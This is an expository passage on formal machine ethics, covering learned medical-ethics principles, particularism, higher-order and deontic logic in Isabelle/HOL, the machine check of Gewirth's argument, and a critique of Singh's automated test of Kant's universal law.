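The learning method was inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A positive example is a pair of options in which the first is preferable, and reversing the pair gives a negative example. The Andersons reported that their medical dilemma had 18 possible cases, and that from four of them the program learned a principle that gave the answer ethicists agreed on in the other 14. Under this principle, a healthcare worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve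 either any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

This principle is short enough for a nurse to read and dispute, and it weighs the duties by degree instead of always placing one above another. It permits challenging a decision that isn't fully autonomous to prevent a small harm, but not to prevent a small loss of benefit. The result is a weaker test of generalisation, because all 18 cases combined the same few scores, which people had assigned.

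Hooker and Kim object that the whole method rests on intuition. They cite experiments in which irrelevant features of a situation changed people's moral judgements, and they argue that professional ethicists do no better. Their evidence for the second claim is indirect, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not test their intuitions. They also point out that designers often justify autonomous machines as a way to remove human error, which is hard to reconcile with training the machines on human judgement.

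The Andersons defended relying on experts by arguing that people who think long and deeply about ethics acquire real expertise. The Andersons would not let a machine decide where the experts disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding, since doing nothing is also a choice. The robot with two fallen patients, for example, cannot avoid deciding.

Hooker and Kim's most specific objection concerns autonomy. Suppose a company could raise its share price by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gained one point of beneficence, the violation of the manager's autonomy would need a score of −10,001 to outweigh their gain. With a single shareholder, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the manager's autonomy should matter more when more people stand to profit from violating it.

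This assumes that the machine adds scores across people, but the principle the program learned does not. It never allows a worker to challenge a fully autonomous decision, however large the benefit. But every training case had one patient, who was also the only person to benefit, so the principle does not cover the manager. The Andersons would need new cases, scores and expert judgements.

Hooker and Kim also reject the label in the medicine example. The only justification they could find for the view that notifying the overseer violates the patient's autonomy was that two respected authors held it. Their own theory derives principles from the consistency of an agent's reasons. Under that theory, the patient merely prefers that the overseer not know, and notifying the overseer does not stop the patient from doing anything. If they are right, the program learned from a wrong answer, and checking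 the learned principle against the experts' judgments would not reveal the error.

### The particularist objection

Moral particularists doubt that there are any true principles for a program to learn. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy bases this view on holism about reasons, the claim that a fact can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you, but if I then discover that you stole it from the library, I have no reason to return it to you at all. Dancy concludes that no list of principles could capture how reasons work, because what each consideration contributes depends on all the others.

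Horty accepts that reasons behave in this way but denies that the conclusion follows. Default rules can reproduce the example:

- If I borrowed the book from you, that is a reason to return it to you.
- If you stole the book from the library, that is a reason to return it to the library.
- If you stole the book, the first rule is excluded.

The loan is a reason to return the book to you if the book is yours, but not if it is stolen, as Dancy describes. Yet all three rules are general and stay the same in both cases, so holism alone does not show that ethics has no principles. A particularist can still reply that the exclusions never end, for the same reason that the exceptions to the ban on disclosure never did.

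Particularists have also borrowed the idea of a default. If any fact could be a reason in the right context, there seems to be no deep difference between pain and the colour of someone's shoelaces. Some particularists therefore hold that pain is a default reason, which counts unless something cancels it, while shoelace colour counts only when the context makes it relevant. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that almost every way of drawing this distinction is either implausible or too weak to help the particularist. Vayrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, examines the proposal that default reasons are those that hold in normal circumstances. "Normal" can't just mean "in most cases", so how often a default reason holds depends on how the world happens to be. Vayrynen concludes that default reasons do not favour particularism over its rivals.

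A related objection concerns how people use rules, whether or not the rules are true. *Sensibility in applied ethics* builds on the philosopher Julius Moravcsik to argue that no set of rules contains the sensibility people need to notice that they are misapplying the rules. In one example, a girl of about ten works out the price of a carpet on a calculator. She misplaces the decimal point and gets an enormous figure, but nothing strikes her as odd because she has no feeling for what carpets cost. One could give her a further rule, such as "check whether the price is plausible", but she could misapply that too.

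The argument is strong against trying to finish the rules before the machine starts work, but weaker against a set of defaults that people keep correcting. In a nonmonotonic logic, the elf's designers could add an exception for sleeping owners without changing the rule about delayed flights, and the elf would still report delays during the day. But the correction depended on an owner who was annoyed by the phone call at 3 a.m. and knew why. The elf could not tell that the call was a mistake, because the call was correct under its rules.

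## What quantifying over properties and maxims adds

The hospital's norms and the elf's rule concern particular kinds of act, such as disclosing a record or phoning an owner. Other ethical claims are more general, and cover every principle, every property of an act, or every maxim (in Kant, the principle an agent acts on). First-order logic, whose quantifiers range only over individuals, cannot state these claims directly. With variables for properties and maxims, one can write:

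- No principle is violated: ∀X (Principle(X) → X(a))
- Whatever is right for me is right for anyone relevantly like me: Right(a) → ∃F (Relevant(F) ∧ F(a) ∧ ∀x (F(x) → Right(x)))
- Act only on universalisable maxims: ∀M (ActsOn(s, M) → Universalisable(M))

Here a is an act and s is an agent. The first formula treats a principle X as a property that acceptable acts have, such as "discloses nothing outside an emergency", so X(a) means that a complies with X.

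People usually call such formulas second-order because they quantify over properties. Strictly, predicates in second-order logic apply only to individuals, whereas "Principle" and "Relevant" apply to properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) places variables for properties of properties in third-order logic. Higher-order logic (HOL) covers all these levels, and Lavanya Singh's formalisation of Kant uses it to quantify over maxims.

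### Gensler's universalizability principle

The American philosopher Harry Gensler worked out the second claim in detail. Gensler, in *Formal Ethics* (1996), drew on Kant and the British philosopher R. M. Hare to build an ethics from principles that resemble laws of logic. One of them is universalizability, the demand to evaluate similar cases similarly. In symbols, it is roughly

Right(a) → ∃F (F(a) ∧ ■∀x (F(x) → Right(x)))

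where ■ means "in every actual or hypothetical case". If an act is right, it has some property F, perhaps a combination of simpler ones, such that any act with F would be right.

Suppose the care robot discloses Adams's data to a heart specialist (act a) and later does the same with Baker's data (act b). Suppose also that the two acts share every property that F may stand for.

1. Right(a), a premise.
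2. F(a) and ■∀x (F(x) → Right(x)) for some F, from line 1 by universalizability.
3. F(b), because the acts share every such property.
4. Right(b), from lines 2 and 3.

A designer who labels the first disclosure right and the second wrong therefore violates the principle. The proof works without identifying F, so the designer doesn't need to know what made the first disclosure right.

Gensler restricts variables such as F to universal properties, which one can describe without evaluative words, proper names or pointer words such as "I" and "now". Without this restriction, F could be "is identical to a", and the principle would be true of every right act but imply nothing about any other act. F could also be "is right", which would make the principle trivial because every right act is right.

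The operator ■ closes another loophole. If the robot has made only one disclosure in a lift, "is a disclosure in a lift" applies to exactly the same act as "is identical to a". The first property applies to more acts than the second only in hypothetical cases where the robot makes other disclosures in lifts.

A universal property need not be morally relevant. For example, "done by a black person" is universal because it contains no name, pointer word or evaluation. A racist can satisfy universalizability by applying the same standard to hypothetical cases in which they themselves are black.

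Gensler adds three axioms: practise what you preach, be consistent, and take the necessary means to your ends. Together the axioms support a version of the golden rule. To be consistent, someone who treats another person in a certain way must think that treatment right. By universalizability, they must also think it would be right if the positions were reversed, and so be willing to receive it. But a racist who would accept the same treatment still satisfies this rule.

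Gensler states such norms as bans on combinations, for example believing that you ought to do something and not doing it. The version "if you believe you ought to do it, do it" would require a person who believes they ought to kill to do so. This resembles the choice between O(d → n) and d → O n for the robot's duty to notify.

### Principles as named objects

First-order logic can imitate these formulas by treating principles and properties as objects with names. "No principle is violated" becomes

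∀p (Principle(p) → Complies(a, p))

and universalizability, leaving out ■, becomes

Right(a) → ∃f (Universal(f) ∧ Has(a, f) ∧ ∀x (Has(x, f) → Right(x)))

The first translation loses little. If a hospital has twelve principles, the formula means that the act complies with each of them, and a machine can check only the principles someone has given it.

Universalizability loses more in the first-order version. In second-order logic, every condition one can write down automatically determines a property. In first-order logic, the property "is a disclosure to a heart specialist in an emergency" exists only if an axiom supplies it. Suppose the designers declare their list of properties complete but omit this one, which is what made disclosing Adams's data right. If no other f on the list satisfies the formula, the program will wrongly conclude that the disclosure was not right.

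Designers can add an axiom for every condition, although this gives them infinitely many axioms. They also have to keep properties apart from ordinary individuals to avoid a form of Russell's paradox. Otherwise, one condition defines an object r that things have exactly when they do not have themselves, so r has itself exactly when it does not.

Even infinitely many such axioms don't give first-order logic the full power of "every property". Suppose a hospital forbids any act that leads to a death through a chain of causes, however long. Let C(x, y) mean that x directly causes y. In second-order logic, "a leads to y" is

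∀X ((∀z (C(a, z) → X(z)) ∧ ∀u∀v ((X(u) ∧ C(u, v)) → X(v))) → X(y))

or "y belongs to every set that contains the direct effects of a and the direct effects of its own members".

No first-order formula has this meaning. Suppose L(a, y) did, and consider the statement L(a, d) together with "a does not lead to d in one step", "a does not lead to d in two steps", and so on for every number of steps. A long enough chain satisfies any finite set of these statements. By the compactness theorem for first-order logic, some model satisfies all of them together. In that model L(a, d) is true, but no finite chain connects a to d. A program with a finite list of events can still search for the chain, so the limitation matters mainly for proofs about all situations.

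### The price of quantifying over properties

The range of the variable X determines what a second-order proof can establish. Under full semantics, X ranges over every set of individuals, and no proof system can prove all the valid formulas and only those. If one could, a program could use it to list all the truths of arithmetic, because a few second-order axioms describe the natural numbers completely. Kurt Gödel proved that no program can list all those truths.

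The American logician Leon Henkin relaxed the semantics in 1950. In a Henkin model, X ranges over a chosen collection of sets, which must include every set that a formula defines. This logic has a complete proof system, but it admits unintended models. The axioms for the natural numbers have models containing extra "numbers" that counting from 0 never reaches, and the formula for "a leads to y" can be true even when no finite chain links a to y. *Second Order Logic* explains that one can reinterpret Henkin models as first-order models with several sorts of object. In effect, Henkin semantics treats properties as named objects, together with all the axioms that say which properties exist.

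| Logic | What a property variable ranges over | Complete proof system | Can rule out unintended models of arithmetic | Decidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, with properties as objects | Whatever objects the axioms supply | Yes | No | No |
| Second-order, Henkin semantics | A chosen collection of sets | Yes | No | No |
| Second-order, full semantics | All sets of individuals | No | Yes | No |

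None of the three is decidable, because no algorithm can decide validity even for ordinary first-order logic.

In their 2019 work on normative theories, Benzmüller and colleagues use Henkin semantics. A formula proved under Henkin semantics is also valid under full semantics, because every full model is a Henkin model. A countermodel could in theory be an unintended model that is not full, but the available model finders return only finite models, which are always full. These finders therefore don't help with a logic that needs infinite models, as one student found with a logic of time and choice.

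Greater expressive power can also make proofs far shorter. In *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) describe a five-premise inference by the logician George Boolos. The shortest proof in the kind of first-order calculus that automated provers build on, which does without intermediate lemmas, has too many steps to write down in this universe. A second-order proof is short, and once a person supplies one definition that quantifies over predicates, the provers find the remaining steps in milliseconds.

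### Obligation as a condition on worlds

To reason about obligation in HOL, one treats a formula as a function from worlds to truth values. If φ is "the robot notifies the patient", then φ w is true when the robot does so in world w. The notation λw. … stands for the function that gives, for each w, the truth value of what follows the dot. R w v means that v is ideal from the standpoint of w. The main definitions are:

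- φ → ψ := λw. (φ w → ψ w)
- O φ := λw. ∀v (R w v → φ v)
- ⌊φ⌋ := ∀w (φ w), meaning that φ is valid

Principle K, an axiom in the usual presentation of standard deontic logic, now has a two-line proof:

1. If O(φ → ψ) and O φ hold at w, then ∀v (R w v → (φ v → ψ v)) and ∀v (R w v → φ v).
2. So φ v → ψ v and φ v hold at every v with R w v, which gives ψ v there, and hence O ψ at w.

Hansson's dyadic obligation, which depends on the best worlds where its condition holds, needs only a longer definition. If v ≥ y means that v is at least as good as y, the definition is

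O(ψ|φ) := λw. ∀v ((φ v ∧ ∀y (φ y → v ≥ y)) → ψ v)

This is the central definition in system E, developed by the Swedish logician Lennart Åqvist. Benzmüller and colleagues encoded system E in about 30 lines of code and proved that a formula is valid in it exactly when the formula's translation is valid in HOL.

Quantifiers carry over in the same way, whether x stands for a patient or a property: ∀x φ(x) becomes λw. ∀x (φ x w). One can therefore write Gensler's principle in the same language as obligation, with ■ as a quantifier over worlds:

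λw. (Right a w → ∃F (Universal F ∧ F a w ∧ ∀v∀x (F x v → Right x v)))

The definitions also make explicit some choices that English can leave unstated. "Every patient" may range over everyone who could exist or only over those who exist in a given world. In the 2026 teaching paper, Benzmüller and colleagues note that a similar choice affects what one can prove in Gödel's argument for the existence of God. In an ethical theory, it could determine whether a duty extends to people who might never be born.

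### The LogiKEy method

LogiKEy, short for "Logic and Knowledge Engineering Framework and Methodology", is Benzmüller and colleagues' procedure for designing ethical and legal theories on top of such definitions. It has three layers, with HOL underneath:

- L1 contains the logics, such as standard deontic logic or system E.
- L2 contains the ethical or legal theories written in those logics.
- L3 contains applications, such as a component that governs a robot.

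The main tool is again Isabelle/HOL. Its Sledgehammer command sends a conjecture to several automated provers, and its model finder is called Nitpick. Leo-III, a separate automated prover, can also do the proving. If a theory gives absurd results, the designer may revise the theory or replace its underlying logic.

Benzmüller and colleagues tested this on a contrary-to-duty case from the European data protection regulation. The regulation requires a company to process personal data lawfully and to erase any data it has processed unlawfully. A contract also requires the company to keep data it has processed lawfully. The company then processes Peter's data unlawfully.

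In standard deontic logic, these norms are inconsistent, as in Chisholm's puzzle. Isabelle's provers found the contradiction within milliseconds and also derived a duty to kill someone called Mary. In system E, Nitpick found a model of the norms and a countermodel to the duty to kill Mary.

The company still cannot derive from System E what it should do now, because the system lacks factual detachment. The duty to erase the data remains conditional on unlawful processing, and the unconditional duty is still to keep the data. A program that uses only the unconditional duties will wrongly conclude that the company should keep the data.

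Later work has concentrated on whether the definitions capture the intended logics. The usual embeddings are "shallow", meaning each formula is itself a function on worlds. In a "deep" embedding, formulas are data that a separate function evaluates. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) develops both. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026), in *Many Logics, One Methodology*, report machine-checked proofs that the two styles agree for propositional and first-order modal logic. They have not yet extended these proofs to higher-order modal logic, which quantifies over properties.

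The same paper argues against basing all formal work on one fixed logic, because users stop noticing that logic's assumptions. An obvious objection is that LogiKEy also interprets every logic in classical HOL. LogiKEy's developers reply that they chose HOL for its expressive power and mature tools, and that the method would work in any sufficiently strong system.

Others have begun to use the library with language models. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) uses LogiKEy's embeddings to check a model's reasoning about what follows from a text. Users can swap one logic module for another, and the choices include standard deontic logic and a conditional logic based on ranked worlds.

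### The machine check of Gewirth's argument

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency holds that every agent who acts for purposes has a right to freedom and well-being. Gewirth thought that agents who deny it contradict the fact that they are agents. Philosophers have largely been sceptical of this claim, as Beyleveld (2011), in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights*, acknowledges. In 2014 András Kornai nevertheless proposed the principle as a way to ensure that an artificial general intelligence would respect human rights. In outline, the argument runs:

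1. I act for some purpose, which makes me an agent.
2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) checked the argument in Isabelle/HOL. They used Carmo and Jones's logic of obligation, with quantifiers over purposes and properties. To handle the word "I", they added the philosopher David Kaplan's theory of context, which makes a sentence's truth depend on the speaker as well as the world. They call a sentence a priori if it is true in every context when evaluated at the world of that context.

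They defined a right as a duty on others. Adams has a right to something if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with his having it. From Gewirth they took the premises that people regard their purposes as good, that whatever they need for a good purpose is also good, and that everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. These were not enough. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, describe several additions:

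- Agency is essential: anyone who is an agent is an agent from every perspective.
- Seeking the good: if something is possible, then it is obligatory given that it is a priori good for someone.
- Ought implies ought to can: if something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. This amends the familiar "ought implies can".
- Interference: someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it is not actually possible.
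- Freedom and well-being are possible for everyone but guaranteed to no one.

With these axioms, Isabelle verified in 2018 that every agent, from their own perspective, has a right to freedom and well-being. In a stronger version from April 2019, every agent has this right from every perspective. Nitpick confirmed that the axioms are consistent by finding a model with one individual and two worlds. Checking the whole proof takes less than a second on a laptop.

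Some of the additions are doubtful. The interference axiom, for example, implies that if a patient cannot have well-being because their illness is incurable, someone must be interfering with their well-being.

More seriously, the formal proof hardly depends on agency. In the proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, the assumption that I act for a purpose leads to step 2, but the proof of steps 3 to 5 uses neither that assumption nor step 2. The right therefore belongs to every individual the theory covers, whether or not that individual can act.

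The "seeking the good" axiom is responsible. Under the rules for conditional obligation in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018), it implies something Gewirth would have rejected. Let s be any state of affairs.

1. If s is possible, then s is obligatory given that s is a priori good for Adams. This is the added axiom.
2. Nothing is obligatory given a condition that holds in no world. This is a rule of the logic.
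3. Whether s is a priori good for Adams does not vary from world to world, so it holds in every world or in none.
4. So if s is possible, s is a priori good for Adams in every world, from lines 1 to 3.
5. So if s is possible but not guaranteed, it ideally ought to be the case, from lines 1 and 4.

If s is "Adams has freedom and well-being", this gives the duty that Gewirth wanted. But the axioms also make it possible that Adams lacks them, so his lacking them is also good for him and ought to be the case. The steps of the original proof then give him a right to lack them. Carmo and Jones's logic allows such conflicting obligations, which is why Nitpick still found a model. A consistency check could not reveal the problem, but using the provers to test whether everything possible is good would have revealed it.

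An ordinary conditional avoids this derivation: if something is possible but not guaranteed, and is a priori good for someone, then it ought to be the case. The argument still works, but it now needs both the premise that I act for a purpose and the axiom that agency is essential. The step from "this is necessarily good for me" to "this ought to be the case" is then an explicit premise, which a sceptic about Gewirth's argument can refuse to accept.

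## Kant's universal law test in a theorem prover

In 1785, Immanuel Kant published a test for maxims, the principles on which people act. Under this universal law test, you may act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a universal law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* lists it alongside formulas about humanity, autonomy and a "kingdom of ends".

The test appeals to programmers because it looks like a procedure. In the version that Millgram attributes to the "New Kantians", you first identify the maxim of the act you are considering, which is what you take yourself to be doing and why. You then ask what would happen if everyone acted on it. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, added the test as an axiom to a logic of obligation in Isabelle/HOL and reported machine-checked proofs that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. Isabelle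 accepted the proofs, but the definitions they rely on have little to do with lying or joking.

### Three readings of the false promise

Kant's best-known example is the maxim "when I am short of money, I will falsely promise to repay a loan in order to get cash". He thought it could not be a universal law, but there are several accounts of why it could not. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished three in a 1985 article.

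- On the logical reading, the universal law is impossible. If everyone made false promises, lenders would stop accepting promises and the practice would die out. Nobody could then make a false promise, so there can be no world in which everyone does.
- On the teleological reading, the law conflicts with a natural purpose. Promises exist so that people can rely on each other, and a law that made them a means of deception would defeat that purpose.
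- On the practical reading, the maxim defeats itself. Once everyone made false promises, no lender would pay out on one, so the borrower would not get the cash.

The readings differ more over acts that do not depend on a convention. One example is a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep. Her maxim passes under the logical reading, because killing stays possible however many people do it. It may fail under the teleological reading, but a designer would first have to encode the purpose of parental care. The practical reading requires only the agent's own purpose, which is already part of the maxim.

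Korsgaard favours the practical reading, and Singh adopts it. On this reading, a mother who kills noisy children so that she can sleep also wills to be alive, because she wills to sleep. If all mothers killed noisy children, her own mother might have killed her, so she could not count on being alive.

### Kroy and the golden rule

The philosopher Moshe Kroy published a partial formalisation of the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, in 1976. As Singh describes it, the central idea is that if an act is permissible for someone, it is permissible for everyone. With A(s) for "s does A", this is roughly

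P A(s) → ∀p P A(p)

for every act A and person s. The formula stops people from making exceptions of themselves, but it is open to the objection that it captures only a golden rule. Suppose the rules permit Smith to make false promises. Kroy's formula requires them to permit everyone else to do so too, and once they do, it has no further objection. What would happen to promising never enters into it. A model in which everyone may do everything satisfies the formula, so it cannot forbid anything by itself. Gensler's universalizability had a similar gap, which let through a racist who would accept the same treatment.

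A program can miss the difference even when it tests what would happen if everyone did the same. In *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*, Diekmann (2023) built a separate Isabelle model that treats the categorical imperative as a generalisation of the golden rule. Diekmann calls it a personal interpretation that partly contradicts Kant, since it judges acts by their observable results. The model represents an intended action as a function that takes a person and a world and either returns the changed world or fails, as when a thief tries to steal from himself.

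The program represents "if everyone acts this way" by having each person act separately in the same starting world and collecting the results. With four people, it gets four worlds, each containing one person's act. This can show that Alice would object if Bob stole from her, but not that promising would collapse if all four made false promises together, because no world contains more than one person's false promise.

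### Powers's three views

Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, took up the more demanding idea that a maxim is forbidden if universalising it leads to a contradiction. He considered a machine that sorts acts into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by testing their maxims for consistency, but worried that the test might be vacuous and forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. In the case of the false promise, for example, "I promise to repay" and "I will not repay" do not contradict each other, and neither do "everyone promises to repay" and "nobody repays". A contradiction appears only if we add that people stop accepting promises that nobody keeps. Powers suggested giving the machine subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules.

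Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, set out three views of how the test works.

On the first view, mere consistency, the machine deduces actions directly from the facts. The second, commonsense practical reasoning, uses nonmonotonic logic, which allows rules to have exceptions. The rule about broken promises is a natural candidate for this logic, since a lender who has just arrived from abroad may still accept a promise. On the third, coherency, ethical deliberation resembles belief revision, the theory of what to give up when a new belief contradicts old ones. A proposed maxim would have to fit the agent's other commitments. But the agent could also restore coherence by keeping the maxim and giving up a commitment to honesty, so the machine needs some account of which commitments to keep.

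Singh claims to meet Powers's technical challenge with a dyadic logic, in which an obligation can hold in one context and not in another. This does not make the reasoning nonmonotonic, however, and the rule about broken promises remains strict unless the designer writes in its exceptions.

### Singh's definitions

Singh presented the system in a bachelor's thesis at Harvard as well as in the shorter paper. Singh argues that Kant's ethics is the most natural theory to automate, not that it is the best one. To judge an act by its consequences, a program needs data on everyone the act affects, whereas a maxim is the same however many people the act affects. The program still needs some knowledge of the world to predict how people would react if everyone adopted the maxim.

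A maxim M is a triple (C, A, G), read as "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". C and G are statements that are true or false in each world. A takes a person as its argument, so A(s) is the statement that s does A.

- **Willing:** s wills M if C → A(s). Whenever the circumstances hold, s does the act.
- **Effectiveness:** M is effective for s if (s wills M) ↔ G. The goal comes about if s wills the maxim, and not otherwise.
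- **Universalisability:** M is not universalisable if, in every world, "everyone wills M" implies that M is not effective for s.
- **Well-formedness:** M is well formed for s if ¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s)) in every world. Singh's intention is that the circumstances should not already contain the act or the goal.

The test itself then reads: for every maxim and every person, if the maxim is well formed and not universalisable, it is prohibited.

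This definition of willing is very weak. It omits the maxim's goal, so anyone who wills a maxim also wills every other maxim with the same circumstances and act. A person who is never short of money wills every maxim that begins "when I am short of money", because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. Olson's logic, in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), instead concerns what an agent can consistently will.

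Leaving well-formedness aside, a maxim M is universalisable exactly when its goal G succeeds in at least one world where everyone wills M. This is because s wills M in any world where everyone does, so "M is effective for s" has the same truth value there as G.

The false promise would therefore pass if there were even one world where everyone makes false promises and lenders still lend. Logic alone does not rule out such a world. To make the maxim fail, a designer has to add an assumption about trust that holds in every world, and any correct proof that it fails has to use that assumption.

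### Adding the test as an axiom

The base logic is Carmo and Jones's, which Benzmüller and colleagues had already embedded in HOL. Singh's definitions add about 100 lines of code. Singh first used the model finder Nitpick to check whether the universal law test already followed from the base logic. Nitpick found a countermodel with one world and one person, so adding the test as an axiom strengthens the logic. After Singh added it, Nitpick found a model of the whole system with one world and two people, which shows that the axioms are consistent.

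Singh found that without the well-formedness requirement, the axiom made the system inconsistent. Suppose, for example, that a maxim pairs an act that someone performs in every world with a goal that no world achieves. Everyone could will this maxim and it would never work, so the test would prohibit it. If a prohibition is a duty not to act, this person would have a duty to do something impossible. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* includes an axiom that rules out such duties.

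Singh concludes from this discovery that "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast" is the wrong kind of principle to test, because it cannot guide anyone's actions. Singh had not found this point in the literature, and offers it as an example of how a theorem prover can help philosophers.

### The proof that lying is prohibited

Singh's proof defines a lie as a maxim whose act is knowingly uttering a falsehood and whose goal requires someone to believe it. The intended argument is that if everyone uttered a certain falsehood, nobody would believe it, so the liar's goal would fail. The proof has five assumptions, and the Isabelle code shows which ones each step uses.

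| Assumption | Does the proof use it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. | Yes |
| 2. The maxim is well formed for everyone, in every world. | Yes |
| 3. The maxim is a lie. | No |
| 4. If everyone utters a falsehood, nobody believes it (the "convention of trust"). | No |
| 5. The circumstances hold in every world. | Yes |

The first step cites assumptions 1, 2 and 5 and concludes that if everyone wills the maxim in every world, the goal fails whenever the circumstances hold. The next step cites assumptions 1 and 2 and concludes that the maxim is not universalisable. The last applies the test to derive the prohibition.

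According to Singh's caption, the proof relies on the definition of lying and the convention of trust, but neither appears in any step. The same steps would prove that any well-formed maxim whose circumstances hold is prohibited, including one about telling the truth.

Singh contrasts the system with Delphi, a machine-learning model that gave moral verdicts without an explicit theory behind them. An early version returned the verdict that one should commit genocide if it made everyone happy, and nobody could determine why. Isabelle has an advantage over Delphi because it records the assumptions, so anyone who reads them can find what is missing.

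### Jokes and the murderer at the door

Critics of Kant have objected that a ban on lying would also cover falsehoods told as jokes. Korsgaard answers that people joke to amuse, which does not require anyone to believe them. Singh defines a joke as a maxim whose act is knowingly uttering a falsehood and whose goal does not require belief. If everyone told the same tall story, nobody would believe it, but it might still amuse people.

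The proof that joking is permissible cites assumptions 1 and 2 and the definition of a joke, but not the convention of trust or Kant's test.

The other case is one Kant and Constant disagreed about, in which a murderer asks where his victim is hiding. In Singh's version, Bill comes to your door looking for Sara, who is at home. If everyone lied to murderers, murderers would presumably stop believing them, so the lie seems to fail the test. Korsgaard replies that Bill cannot announce that he is a murderer. He has to suppose that you don't know who he is, so your maxim is to lie to a liar, which can still work when everyone adopts it.

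Singh writes this argument as three assumptions:

- Your goal of protecting Sara requires Bill to believe that she is not at home.
- If one person thinks another is uttering a falsehood, the first does not believe it.
- If everyone has adopted a maxim, people expect others to act on it whenever they think those others believe its circumstances hold.

Bill thinks you take him for an honest visitor. By the third assumption, he has no reason to expect the lie that people tell murderers, so he believes you, and Sara survives. The argument does not cover a murderer who admits his intentions. Korsgaard thinks you should refuse to answer him.

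None of this reasoning enters the Isabelle proof, which cites only two facts, that Bill's own maxim is well formed and that there is a murderer at the door. Singh acknowledges in a code comment that the common-sense assumptions go unused, and explains that they are too weak to produce a prohibition against lying to a liar. If so, the lie is weakly permitted, since nothing forbids it. But failing to derive a prohibition does not prove a permission, and the program reports a proof.

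### Why every well-formed maxim fails

The unused assumptions all result from the definition of well-formedness. A conditional in classical logic is false only if its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. The definition as Singh prints it therefore implies the following.

1. In every world, ¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A(s)), because M is well formed for s.
2. In every world, C is true, while G and A(s) are false, from line 1.
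3. In every world, C → A(s) is false, so s does not will M.
4. There is no world where everyone wills M, from line 3.
5. In every world, "if everyone wills M, then M is not effective for s" is true, because its "if" part is false.
6. M is not universalisable, from line 5.
7. M is prohibited, from line 6 and Kant's test.

So the test prohibits every well-formed maxim. Such a maxim fails because nobody could possibly adopt it, regardless of its effects. The problem starts at line 2, because a maxim can be well formed for someone only if that person performs the act in no possible world. If you lie to get money in even one possible world, your maxim is not well formed and the test does not apply to it.

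The code appears to use the same definition. Nitpick found a countermodel showing that the test did not follow from the base logic. The maxim in that countermodel had true circumstances, a false act and a false goal, as line 2 requires.

The derivation above also weakens the proofs of permissibility. By that derivation a well-formed joke is prohibited, but by Singh's theorem it is permissible. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", as it usually does in deontic logic, then no maxim can satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem is true but applies to no joke. The theorem about the murderer has the same defect, because it also assumes that your maxim is well formed.

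Singh's consistency check could not detect this. Nitpick found a model of the axioms, but the check did not require that model to contain a well-formed joke.

### A repair and its limits

A small change brings the definition closer to Singh's description of it. Well-formedness could require that C → G is false in at least one world, and that C → A(s) is false in at least one world. The circumstances then do not guarantee the act or the goal, but there can still be worlds where the agent acts and succeeds. With this change, the proof about lying works as Singh intended:

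1. Take any world where everyone wills the lie. The circumstances hold there (assumption 5), so everyone utters the falsehood.
2. Nobody there believes it, by the convention of trust (assumption 4).
3. The liar's goal requires someone to believe it (assumption 3), so the goal fails.
4. This is true of every world where everyone wills the lie, so the maxim is not universalisable and the test prohibits it.

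Without assumption 4, step 2 fails, and the gullible listeners provide a countermodel.

The proof about jokes still fails after this change. A joke can now pass the test, since there can be a world where everyone tells it and it still amuses people. But the axiom states only that maxims that fail are prohibited, so passing does not prove that a maxim is permissible. A designer who wants to derive permissions has to add the converse or assume that an action is permitted unless it violates a principle.

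Kjos-Hanssen also showed that in the base logic, Carmo and Jones's system, a single prohibition on something people can do creates unrelated duties for anyone who breaks it. The original axiom avoids this problem because it prohibits only acts that nobody could perform. A repaired axiom would prohibit lies that people can tell, so someone who lied might then have an unrelated duty, such as burning a letter.

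Even after the repair, a maxim fails automatically if there is no world where everyone wills it. Sometimes that is the right result, because Singh wants the system to prohibit maxims that would be impossible as universal laws, and these fail on the logical reading too. But the test can also prohibit a maxim such as "when a nurse calls for help, be the first to arrive, so that the patient gets help quickly". Two people cannot both be first, so if the nurse calls in every world, there is no world where everyone wills this maxim.

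The test could prohibit a maxim only if everyone wills it in at least one world. It would then no longer prohibit the helpful colleague's maxim, but it would also fail to prohibit maxims that are wrong because not everyone could act on them. Rewording the maxim as "try to arrive first" would also avoid the prohibition, since everyone can try, but the verdict would then depend on the wording.

### The eight tests

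Singh also wrote eight tests of how well a formalisation matches Kantian philosophy and applied them to Carmo and Jones's logic with nothing added, Kroy's formalisation and Singh's own.

| Test | Plain logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The universal law test adds something to the base logic | No | Yes | Yes |
| An obligation for one person is an obligation for everyone | No | Yes | Yes |
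| Obligations never contradict each other | No | No | Yes |
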